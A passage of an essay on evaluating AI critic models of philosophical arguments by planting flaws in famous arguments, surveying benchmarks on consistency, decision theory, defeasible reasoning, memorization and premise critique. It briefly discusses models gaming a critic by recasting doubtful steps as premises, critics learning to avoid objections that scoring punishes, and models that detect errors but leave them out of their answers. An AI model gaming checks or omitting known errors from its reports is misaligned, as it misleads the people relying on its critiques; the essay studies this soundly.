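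These checks make a programming slip very unlikely, but they cannot show that the symbols mean what a philosopher would want them to mean, because both proof assistants started from the same symbols. For example, Koons's *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof* explains that Gödel's "necessary existence" is much stronger than the ordinary notion. Suppose God exists in every possible world but did not have to create ours. God then has a property that God could have lacked, so nothing had to have the complete set of properties that makes up God's essence. God therefore exists necessarily in the ordinary sense but not in Gödel's. So a philosopher could call ordinary necessary existence positive and still reject assumption 5.

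This is a good objection to Gödel's argument, but it does not affect the contradiction, which follows from the definitions he wrote in symbols. An author who writes in prose can still object to someone else's choice of symbols.

Language models now help with this work. Benzmüller used Anthropic's Claude to prepare the formal files for his paper on modal collapse. Of the 170 statements in those files, 125 were accepted as theorems by Isabelle's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs. Nearly all of the rest depend on logical models that Nitpick found. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so readers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, but somebody must still confirm that each formal statement matches the paper's claim.

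In July 2026 Benzmüller also suggested in a talk that AI systems might settle three questions that his study with Scott had left open. Proofs answering the questions about one of the logics followed within a day. They seemed to rely on names for worlds, so he did not circulate them and carried out the audit. The proofs he later published do not need such names. The episode suggests that finding a proof may now take less time than establishing what it proves.

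### Consistent and wrong

Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a position is true. Benzmüller and Scott show that if one replaces Gödel's axioms about positive properties with matching axioms about negative ones, the same reasoning proves that an Evil-like being necessarily exists. The proof assistant accepts both derivations because it has no information about which properties are good.

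ACCoRD, one of the tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies the idea of consistency to the beliefs of language models. A model gives the probability of a claim A, and another copy of the same model gives the probability that A and B are both true. The answers should satisfy:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability that determinism is true, and a 40% probability that determinism is true and nobody is morally responsible. Every philosopher can agree that these answers conflict, whatever they think about free will. As with Gödel's axioms, we can't tell from the conflict alone which answer is wrong.

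Cooper and colleagues used models to generate nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. Some concern preferences instead of probabilities. An automated pipeline checked them all. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count toward the index. As of August 2026, even the best model scored well below perfect.

Checking constraints by hand matters because a constraint can assume a disputed premise. For example, a constraint might require a model to assign "this creature is conscious" at least as high a probability as "this creature is an exact physical copy of a conscious person". That requirement takes a side in the debate about philosophical zombies, whereas the constraint on A and B depends only on the meaning of "and".

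Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as a sign that one should not trust a model's reasoning on those questions, but consistency doesn't show that the reasoning can be trusted. A model could satisfy the constraint above by answering 50% to everything, and a model that was almost certain no adult human is conscious could be perfectly consistent. So although a tamperer can plant conflicting probabilities in an essay and certify that they conflict, catching the conflict is little evidence of how well a critic judges either claim.

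### Asking what follows from a theory

DTBench, also part of the index, tests reasoning about choices in which someone has predicted the model's behaviour or the model is interacting with near copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of its 407 multiple-choice questions, and Emery Cooper independently validated them all. The index excludes another 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as which decision theory it favours.

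The separation is useful in Newcomb's problem, where philosophers who disagree about how many boxes to take can still agree on what a given theory recommends. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause, so it recommends taking both.

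A tamperer could write that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in this case. As with the misreport of Singer, people on both sides would call that a mistake. But two members of one team decided which DTBench answers were right, and a check by independent decision theorists would give more reason to trust those answers. The questions are also now too easy to distinguish the best models, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

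### Arguments that later reasons can defeat

Few philosophical arguments are meant to be as certain as a proof. Usually the premises support the conclusion unless something else counts against it, and logicians call such reasoning defeasible. For example, if a notice lists a library's closing time as six, it is reasonable to conclude that the library closes at six. Someone could object that the notice actually lists five, that the librarian said five, or that the notice is from last year. The last objection removes the reason for trusting the notice without disputing what it lists or proposing another closing time.

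*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is a test of defeasible reasoning that a program can score. Each problem specifies premises, rules, which claims conflict and which reasons are stronger, and the program computes which claims survive. The benchmark has 1,440 problems of twelve kinds. In some, a model must find where the support for a claim fails and what defeats it. In others, it must add something that overturns or rescues a claim. For these, the program applies the addition and checks the result instead of comparing the addition with a stored answer, so an unexpected objection can still earn full credit.

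Deveci and colleagues checked the program against a separately written one, and the two agreed on the status of every claim in 11,400 evaluations. But scores depend on a stipulated rule for weighing arguments. In half of the problems, the rule compares arguments by their final uncertain steps, and in the other half by their weakest parts. Philosophers may dispute either rule, but they can agree on what follows once a problem specifies one.

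The best of the 18 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely. The 18 did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Diagnosing defeat, the task closest to what a critic does, was one of Gemini's weakest. It solved only 57.5% of these problems completely, although its average score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100. When its answer was not completely correct, it had usually found most of what was wrong with the argument but missed or misjudged some part.

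Deveci and colleagues also used the program's verdicts to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The share of new problems it solved rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, but unevenly:

| Kind of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an argument to get a required result | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Analysing an argument | 16.4% | 26.6% |

The second row is discouraging for anyone hoping to train critics this way, because the model became good at constructing attacks and defences but improved much less at working out the status of an existing argument. Accuracy rose by only one or two points on three ordinary-language tests of defeasible reasoning and did not change on two others, including one about revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

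Nearly all the problems are in symbols, so they leave out the translation from prose that caused trouble with Gödel's argument. In one kind of task that includes translation, the model reads a description in controlled English and writes the formal version, and the program checks whether the same claims survive in it as in the version the problem's designers intended. The check is possible because the intended version exists before the model starts. A philosopher's essay has no such original, but a tamperer could create one by writing the formal argument first, planting the flaw there, and then turning it into prose.

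## Corrupting famous arguments and the problem of memorization

Writing a formal argument from scratch takes skill, and the result may not resemble anything philosophers discuss. A tamperer can instead take a well-known argument that experts regard as valid, change one step so that the argument no longer works, and record the change. The original then serves as a control without extra work, but it may not be a clean one, because philosophers may have found faults in it and the critic model's training data probably contains many copies of it.

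### Four kinds of edit

Most edits fall into a few kinds. The examples below alter arguments from earlier sections.

| Edit | Example | How a charitable reader could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a premise | Delete "if zombies are conceivable, they are possible" | Supply the missing line |
| Shift a quantifier or a word like "necessarily" | Move from "everything has some cause" to "some one cause is everything's" | Add a substantial assumption about causes |
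| Change a term's sense | Let "could have done otherwise" mean "would have if she had chosen to" in one premise and "could have with the same past and laws" in the other | Use one sense throughout, which leaves a valid argument with a disputed premise |
| Strengthen the conclusion | Have Singer's argument conclude that we ought to give away everything we spend on ourselves | Add the premise that nothing we buy for ourselves is morally significant |

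Dropping a premise is the weakest way to plant a flaw, because anyone who knows the zombie argument, for example, will supply the missing premise without noticing. Shifting a quantifier or the word "necessarily" works better, because the premises and conclusion stay explicit and a countermodel can show that the step fails.

Altering an argument doesn't always introduce a flaw. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested models on real mathematical proofs with one small change in each, such as "irrational" replaced with "rational", and used unaltered proofs as controls. Models found the errors much less often in longer proofs, but the paper warns that the data can be noisy. A changed word may, for instance, occur in a remark that the proof doesn't need. Anyone who corrupts an argument should therefore prove that the original is valid and give a countermodel to the altered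 version, just as a bug planted in code must make a passing test fail.

The kind of edit also affects how hard the flaw is to find. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares two ways of corrupting proofs whose steps rewrite expressions using stated rules. In one, a line cites a rule that doesn't apply, which a model can detect directly. In the other, the rule applies but the line gives the wrong result, so the model has to work out the right result and compare the two. Errors of the second kind are harder for models to describe. A model's score on one kind of edit may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on another.

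### The Consequence Argument

Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, from his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), is the best-known defence of the claim that if determinism is true, no one could ever have done otherwise. In one version, Np means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, a choice about whether p. The box □ means "necessarily", and ⊃ is the material conditional. Information Philosopher, a website, reproduces the two rules of inference:

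- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p ⊃ q), infer Nq.

According to Alpha, no one has a choice about what is necessary, such as whether 2 + 2 = 4. Beta looks just as natural. If I have no choice about whether the power fails, and no choice about whether a power failure stops the lift, I seem to have no choice about whether the lift stops.

Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some time in the distant past, L the laws of nature, and P any true proposition, such as that Ann signs a letter today.

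1. □((P₀ & L) ⊃ P), which follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from line 1.
3. N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NP₀, a premise: no one has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L ⊃ P), from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, a premise: no one has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So if determinism is true, no one ever had a choice about whether Ann signs the letter.

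### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Alpha and Beta together lead to a further rule, agglomeration: from Np and Nq, infer N(p & q). *The Consequence Argument*, a set of course notes, gives the derivation:

1. It is a logical truth that if q, then if p, then p & q. So by Alpha, no one has a choice about it.
2. No one has a choice about q. So by Beta, no one has a choice about whether, if p, then p & q.
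3. No one has a choice about p. So by Beta again, no one has a choice about p & q.

Hausmann quotes McKay and Johnson's counterexample to agglomeration. Suppose that I don't toss a coin but could have. Let p be that the coin does not fall heads, and q that it does not fall tails. Both are true. I had no choice about p, because I could not have made the coin fall heads, and likewise for q. But I did have a choice about p & q, because I could have tossed the coin, and it would then have fallen heads or tails. Agglomeration therefore fails, which seems to show that Beta is invalid.

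In 2000, van Inwagen accepted an objection to his 1983 argument. A researcher who had used that argument as a clean control would have marked the objection as a false alarm.

Even so, not everyone agrees that Beta is invalid. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the counterexample depends on how we read "no choice" and on a disputed principle about conditionals. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, either the coin would have fallen heads if I had tossed it, or it would have fallen tails. Suppose it would have fallen heads. Then I could have done something such that p would have been false, and in that sense I did have a choice about p. On this theory, the coin is not a counterexample and Beta is valid. Philosophers also disagree about what a counterexample to Beta must show. Matija Bajić argues that a strong reading of two proposed conditions makes constructive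 debate much harder.

Ted Warfield raised a different problem in a passage on the Information Philosopher site, where he accuses van Inwagen of a fallacy. Van Inwagen wants to show that determinism and free will cannot both exist in any possible world. But lines 4 and 6 are about the past and laws of our world, which could have been different. At most, then, the argument shows that no one has a choice if determinism is true in our world. If Warfield is right, this famous argument already has the flaw that the last edit in the table introduces, a conclusion too strong for its premises.

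### Planting a slip in a repaired version

A tamperer needs a version whose steps are beyond reasonable doubt. One common repair, which van Inwagen himself adopted and *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* discusses, is to define "no choice" more strictly. Under the stricter definition, no one has a choice about a truth only if no one could have done anything such that, had they done it, the truth might have been false. If I had tossed the coin, it might have fallen heads, so in the strict sense I did have a choice about p.

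Another repair replaces Beta with a simpler rule: if no one has a choice about p, and q necessarily follows from p, then no one has a choice about q. *Choices, conditionals, and necessity* (2020) explains that the coin example does not refute this rule, though similar examples do.

Combining the two repairs gives a good control. Call a truth fixed if it would still have been true whatever anyone had done, out of all the things they could have done. Let H be a complete description of the distant past and the laws of nature.

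1. It is fixed that H is true.
2. Necessarily, if H is true, Ann signs the letter.
3. So it is fixed that Ann signs the letter.
4. So Ann could not have left it unsigned.

Whatever anyone had done, H would still have been true, and Ann signs in every possible world where H is true, so she would still have signed. The argument is valid, but line 1 is disputed. Compatibilists can reject it, for example by holding that if Ann had left the letter unsigned, the laws or the distant past would have been slightly different.

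The tamperer now changes lines 1 and 3:

1. H is true.
2. Necessarily, if H is true, Ann signs the letter.
3. So, necessarily, Ann signs the letter.
4. So Ann could not have left it unsigned.

Line 3 does not follow, because "necessarily" applies to the whole conditional in line 2 but only to the signing in line 3. The same mistake would lead us from "necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried" and "Tom is a bachelor" to "necessarily, Tom is unmarried", although Tom could have married. A countermodel has two possible worlds. In ours, H is true and Ann signs. In the other, H is false and she doesn't. Lines 1 and 2 are true in our world, and line 3 is false.

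People on both sides of the free will debate can accept this label. The corrupted argument no longer uses the premise that compatibilists reject. If its steps worked, van Inwagen could have proved his conclusion without defending any claim about whether people can affect the past.

A charitable reader still has several ways to repair the argument:

- She could take "necessarily" in line 3 to mean "given H". Line 3 then follows, but line 4 does not, so the gap has only moved. The record should give credit for finding it in either place.
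- She could add that H is necessary, as someone who accepts the modal collapse in Gödel's argument would. The tamperer can rule this out by having the author write that the past and the laws could have been different.
- She could recognize the Consequence Argument and restore the premise that H is fixed. The tamperer can rule this out by having the author write that the argument relies on lines 1 and 2 alone.

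The last repair could come from charity or from memory, and a critic's verdict may look the same either way.

### How memory misleads in both directions

A critic that knows the Consequence Argument may read "H is true" as the familiar premise about the fixed past. It would then approve the corrupted version and miss a flaw it could have found in an unfamiliar argument.

Another critic may notice that line 1 normally mentions what is fixed, and object because this version differs. It would get credit for finding the flaw without judging the step. The same critic might object just as confidently to a change that improved the argument. It could also recite the untossed coin objection against the repaired version, where it no longer works.

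Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, studied the first problem by altering the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. They also checked that the models understood the new rules by asking simple questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though mostly better than chance. Models that did well on an original task also tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues therefore see reasoning and reciting as abilities that can coexist.

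Their logic task is especially relevant to disputed premises. Models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and they did better when they believed the premises. They also did better when a conclusion they believed did follow, or one they disbelieved did not. A critic with compatibilist leanings might similarly find gaps more readily in van Inwagen's argument than in a reply to it. All these models are now several generations old.

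### Altered puzzles and riddles

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, came closest to the design that philosophy needs. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and made small edits that left each one trivially easy. One puzzle is about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, and the answer is obviously yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves them all maroon.

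For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version of the easy puzzle on a new subject. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these 64 puzzles.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy altered version | Same easy problem, new subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
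| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| OpenAI o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this comparison did better on the new subject than on the altered puzzle, although the two have the same logic, so resemblance to the famous puzzle must have misled them. The effect was smaller for o3, one of the strongest models at the time, than for most of the others.

A model could also give the right answer while reciting a memorized solution. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes but reused the algebra from the famous solution and never described how the chameleons should meet. A critic could likewise reject the altered argument about Ann for a reason that applies to the original instead, so researchers need to score the critic's explanation as well as its verdict.

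Identifying the errors in a chain of reasoning is harder to automate than checking its answer. For *Phantom Recall* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that models often gave stock solutions that didn't fit the altered versions. Their automated judge agreed with people about 96% of the time on whether an answer was correct, but only 71% of the time on which errors the reasoning contained.

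In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured memorization directly. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

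The researchers then gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory caused some of the mistakes. But the models answered without extended reasoning and were limited to a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less affected than the others, so a current model that can reason at length may make few of these mistakes.

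### False versions of theorems

Altered theorems are closer to corrupted arguments, because the subject is difficult and the altered text looks plausible. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev built *BrokenMath* (2025) from problems in that year's mathematics competitions, which most models could not have seen in training. GPT-5-mini used each solution to write a false statement that would look believable to someone who did not know the solution. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then revised the statements and removed any that were meaningless or too easy to spot. In one problem, "has a nonreal root" became "has no nonreal root".

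The researchers asked models to prove the 504 false statements. GPT-5 did best, but still offered a "proof" for 29% of them. On problems that required a proof, it accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% of the time when it couldn't. A critic may therefore miss a flaw because the argument is too hard for it, even if it hasn't memorized the original. But these rates probably overstate the problem for critics, since asking for a proof suggests that one exists.

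*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test, BrokenArXiv, which uses altered theorems from recent research papers. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a false proof in 72% of cases, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 and under 20% for many other models. The altered statements are false if the original theorems are true. Mathematicians can usually assume this because the papers contain proofs, but philosophers rarely have an established result to start from.

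BrokenArXiv contains only false statements, so a model can raise its score by rejecting everything. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, show how much this matters. They trained a small model on matched pairs of true and false statements. On one BrokenArXiv task its score rose from 40% to 87%, but they did not take this at face value. They also tested it on 200 true and 200 false statements and calculated a discrimination gap:

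gap = P(says "false" | statement is false) − P(says "false" | statement is true)

A model that rejects everything has a gap of zero. Training raised the gap from about zero to 27.5 percentage points, so the model had learned something. But it now rejected 51.5% of the true statements, up from 38.5%.

A test with only valid arguments has the reverse problem. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) tested models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions on matched pairs of arguments. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", they usually continued with "Sam made dinner", which follows. Given "Sam made dinner" as the second premise, they usually continued with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't. Testing only the valid arguments would have made the models appear to reason logically.

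### Testing philosophical arguments

No published study appears to test whether language models detect corrupted versions of famous philosophical arguments. The closest work is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, in which models rate critiques of a position rather than look for a planted change. The paper raises the concern that training models to please users or to be safe might make them worse at questioning accepted ideas, but newer and larger models from the same company generally rated critiques better. This is encouraging, though the improvement could come from better judgment or from greater familiarity with the philosophical literature.

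A study that separated the two would need several versions of each argument:

- **Famous arguments**, each intact, harmlessly reworded and corrupted. In a reworded version of the repaired Consequence Argument, Ann's letter might become Ben's boat, with the premises in a different order. The rewording should change at least as much text as the corruption does.
- **Unfamiliar arguments**, in the same three versions. Philosophers could write new ones and keep them offline until the test.
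- **The famous structure on a new subject**, both intact and corrupted.

The new subject should not make the conclusion absurd, or a critic could reject the argument without finding the slip. A card game in which players turn over cards in order and never make a decision would work:

1. The cards lay in this order, and the players follow the rules.
2. Necessarily, if the cards lay in this order and the players follow the rules, Mia wins.
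3. So, necessarily, Mia wins.
4. So neither player can change the result.

The conclusion is plausible, but line 3 still does not follow, because someone could have shuffled the cards differently.

Researchers should also avoid naming the famous argument. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) argues that a test beginning "You know the Trolley Problem" may trigger an answer learned in training, and adds a version that describes the trolley and the tracks without naming the case.

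Researchers could ask the critic to restate line 1 before asking for a critique. If it answers that the past is fixed, it has substituted the original line for the one in the text. The completion test from the riddle study would show which arguments it has memorized.

Someone must also examine objections to the intact versions, since even a carefully repaired argument may have an unintended fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had a panel judge each objection to 15 unaltered papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and the panel could mark an objection as ambiguous. Results can also depend on whether researchers count false alarms or divide them by the number of objections. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false alarms on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its objections fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

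### Reading the results

The next table gives invented figures for how often four imaginary critics object to the step that the tamperer altered, or to the matching step in an unaltered version. The reasoner judges the step itself. The reciter treats any text that resembles the famous original as if it were the original. The change spotter objects to departures from texts it remembers. The constant objector objects to nearly everything.

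| Version (invented data) | Reasoner | Reciter | Change spotter | Constant objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, intact | 10% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| Famous, reworded | 10% | 5% | 60% | 80% |
| Famous, corrupted | 75% | 25% | 80% | 85% |
| Unfamiliar, intact | 10% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, reworded | 10% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, corrupted | 70% | 65% | 30% | 85% |
| New subject, intact | 10% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
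| New subject, corrupted | 70% | 65% | 30% | 85% |

If researchers tested only corrupted famous arguments, the constant objector would score highest. Adding the intact originals would reveal that its discrimination gap is only 85 − 80 = 5 points. But the change spotter would then rank first with a gap of 80 − 5 = 75 points, ahead of the reasoner's 65.

Comparing against the reworded arguments corrects this. The change spotter's gap falls to 80 − 60 = 20 points, while the reasoner's stays at 65. On a new subject, where memory helps little, the change spotter's gap is 10 points.

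The reciter has the opposite problem. Its gap is 20 points on famous arguments but 55 points (65 − 10) on arguments with the same structure and a new subject. It can detect the slip, but its memory of the famous versions interferes. The models Malek and colleagues tested showed a milder form of this pattern.

Real results would be noisier. With 20 arguments in each row, a score of 65% would be compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. Philosophers may struggle to find many more famous arguments with undisputed steps. Researchers could corrupt each argument in several ways, but a critic that has memorized one version will probably make related mistakes on all of them.

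The two effects of memory could also cancel out. Suppose a critic reads half of the altered famous arguments as if they were unchanged and spots the changes in the other half from memory. Its average score on famous arguments might match its average on unfamiliar ones, even though it judged none of the famous ones on their merits. Researchers should therefore compare results argument by argument, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles, and check whether the critic's verdicts depend on how well it remembers each original.

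## What a critic learns when only undisputed flaws are planted

A careful tamperer will plant errors that philosophers on every side recognize as flaws, such as a "necessarily" moved to the wrong place, a contradiction or a misreported theory. Each label is then reliable, but the flaws don't resemble those in real philosophical writing. Philosophers argue mostly about premises, and they seldom agree that a particular premise is false. A critic trained on undisputed flaws therefore gets much more practice at checking steps than at challenging premises.

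### An invented example

Suppose that 70 of 100 weak arguments have a false premise and the other 30 have an invalid step. Experts agree about 27 of the invalid steps but only 5 of the false premises. A researcher who wants reliable labels keeps those 32 arguments and discards the rest.

She then tests a critic that catches 20% of premise flaws and 90% of inferential flaws.

| Test | Premise flaws caught | Inferential flaws caught | Score |
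|---|---|---|---|
| The 32 agreed flaws | 1 of 5 | 24.3 of 27 | 25.3 / 32 = 79% |
| All 100 flaws | 14 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 41 / 100 = 41% |

The critic looks good on the first test because that test contains few of the flaws it tends to miss. The first test can also rank critics in the wrong order. A second critic that catches 60% of premise flaws and 80% of inferential ones would score 77% on the agreed flaws, slightly below the first critic, but 66% on the full set, above the first critic.

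The real gap could be larger, because premises that nearly everyone rejects are probably easier to spot than disputed ones. If the first critic caught all 5 agreed premise flaws but still only 20% of the other 65, it would score 92% on the agreed flaws and 45% on the full set.

Reporting the two kinds of flaw separately helps a little, because readers would then see that the critic caught only 1 of the 5 premise flaws. But with so few items, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, and these five are unusual premise flaws.

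The 70 to 30 split is a guess. Chalmers observes that philosophers tend to answer an argument by finding a premise to deny. This suggests that most disagreement is about premises, but it does not show how many of those premises are false. The researcher also cannot build the full test, because nobody can certify which 70 premises are false.

### How scoring can punish good objections

A skewed test misleads the people who read the results. In training, the same skew changes the critic.

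For the altered free will argument, the record lists the missing condition about determinism as the only flaw. A critic might instead attack premise 1, that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, with the case of the woman who has a device in her brain. Many philosophers think this is a strong objection, but the critic loses credit for it if every objection that does not match the record counts as a false alarm.

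Suppose a critic gains a point for the planted flaw and loses a point for any other objection. If it objects to one premise in each of the 32 arguments, it can find the planted flaw at most 5 times and will lose a point at least 27 times, for a total of −22 or worse. Objecting to one step in each argument could earn up to +22. An objection is worth making only if it has a better than even chance of being the planted flaw. The critic will learn to object to "no adult human is conscious" but not to Singer's strong principle.

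Clean controls make this worse. The intact free will argument also contains premise 1, and its record lists no flaws, so the critic loses another point for the same objection.

The problem is milder in code, where raters can check an unexpected bug. A tamperer can also plant the kinds of mistakes programmers make, since a test can confirm any of them. Planted bugs may still differ from natural ones, as they did in the CriticGPT study, but the tamperer doesn't have to leave out a whole category of bugs because experts disagree about it.

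A critic that checks only inferences would still be useful to someone who knew its limits, much as a proofreader is useful to someone who doesn't expect fact-checking. But readers may take the lack of an objection to a premise as approval of it.

Writers could also exploit this limit, deliberately or not. Any argument becomes valid if its author adds a suitable premise. If developers train a language model to write essays that this critic cannot fault, the model can learn to turn each doubtful step into an explicit premise. The essays would then contain fewer invalid steps but just as many doubtful claims.

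### Detectors that recognize a pattern

Fallacy datasets have a different gap. They contain almost no unflawed arguments that share a fallacy's pattern. Singh and colleagues point out that a detector must both decide whether an argument is fallacious and name the fallacy. Because of this gap, a detector can score well without learning, for example, which authorities are worth citing.

To test this, Singh and colleagues added the missing arguments. They started with comments from CoCoLoFa whose writers had committed fallacies on purpose. For each comment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an argument on the same topic, of similar length and style, that used the same pattern properly. For instance, if a comment cited a talk-show host on climate change, the matched argument would cite a climatologist. A second model, from DeepSeek, removed arguments that didn't follow the intended pattern or that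 changed the conclusion, and 655 arguments remained.

The main detector was a small language model trained on CoCoLoFa. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the dataset's own unflawed comments and 58.9% of the matched arguments. Three people checked 72 matched arguments, including some built from a second dataset, and judged 67 valid, so hidden fallacies explain little of the difference.

But the detector might flag arguments just because a machine wrote them. To test this, Singh and colleagues had the same pipeline write a second argument for each comment, on the same topic but with a different pattern of reasoning. They then counted how often the detector gave each new argument the label of the original fallacy. If the writing style caused the false alarms, both kinds of argument should get that label about equally often.

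The detector gave the original label to only 0.4% of the arguments with a different pattern. In 85.9% of cases it chose the fallacy that shares the argument's pattern. It had learned to identify patterns, not to judge whether an argument used them well. People who checked 40 of the arguments found only 77.5% of them valid, so some of these labels may have been correct by accident, but this does not explain why the labels followed the pattern so closely.

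The same tendency appeared in ordinary comments. Annotators found 13 unflawed comments that used a fallacy's pattern, and the detector flagged 7 of them, compared with 21 of 110 other genuine arguments. Thirteen comments are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but no model wrote them for the experiment.

General-purpose models, with no special training on these datasets, also raised more false alarms on the matched arguments in two of three cases. The last column shows how much more often each model gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments than to arguments with a different pattern.

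| Detector | False alarms: dataset's own comments | False alarms: matched arguments | Effect of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the effect weakens as models become more capable. The two Claude models fit this conclusion, but two models are weak evidence, and the mid-sized Qwen model showed the smallest effect. The general-purpose models also had to answer without reasoning first. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, without asking for a type, all three flagged the matched arguments less often than the dataset's own comments. Asking a model to name a fallacy may cause some of the false alarms.

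The study does not measure the skew toward inferential flaws. In the study, leaving unflawed arguments out of the training data led to false alarms, whereas leaving out premise flaws would lead a critic to overlook flaws. In both cases, a detector can learn any feature that happens to separate the flawed texts from the rest.

A tamperer who shifts "necessarily" in many arguments should therefore also include valid arguments with the same word in the same places:

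1. Necessarily, H is true.
2. Necessarily, if H is true, Ann signs the letter.
3. So, necessarily, Ann signs the letter.

H is again a complete description of the distant past and the laws of nature. Most philosophers would reject line 1, but line 3 follows. Without such controls, a critic could learn to object whenever a conclusion contains "necessarily".

### Premise errors that go unmentioned

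A model may also be able to find a flawed premise and still not report it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested this with the Premise Critique Bench, a set of 1,200 mathematics problems to which they had added errors. In one problem, a library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. A model that answers only "20 Spanish books" has not reported the contradiction.

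The errors were of four types. In the first, a problem contained two conflicting premises, as in the library example. In the second, a statement conflicted with what several premises jointly implied. In the third, the model was asked to continue a partial solution that contained a mistake. In the fourth, the model was given a flawed solution and then asked a related question that did not concern the mistake.

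Li and colleagues presented each flawed problem twice, once without comment and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. A model succeeded if it identified and reported the error. The table shows four of the fifteen models.

| Model | No warning | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
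| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest score of all fifteen models without a warning about errors and the second highest with one. It could find most of the errors but hardly ever reported them unless asked. Li and colleagues found no consistent link between how well a model reasoned and how well it criticized premises. Some models identified an inconsistency while reasoning but left it out of their answers.

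Developers normally tell a critic to look for flaws, so the higher figures are more relevant. But a critic that earns credit only for finding invalid steps has a strong incentive to look only for those. It could end up behaving like o4-mini without the warning, and tend not to question premises even though it can.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may point out errors more often. The errors are also easier to verify than flaws in disputed premises, because anyone can see that 10% and 20% conflict, while a critic that questions Singer's strong principle has no second sentence to compare it with.

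### Matching a critique to the record

Researchers often decide whether a critic has found a planted flaw by comparing its explanation with a hidden description of the flaw. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Tampered ML* to check why models chose one research proposal over another. They took experiments from published machine-learning papers and had a language model plant one methodological flaw in each. The typical proposal was about 1,050 words, and the edit changed about 2% of it.

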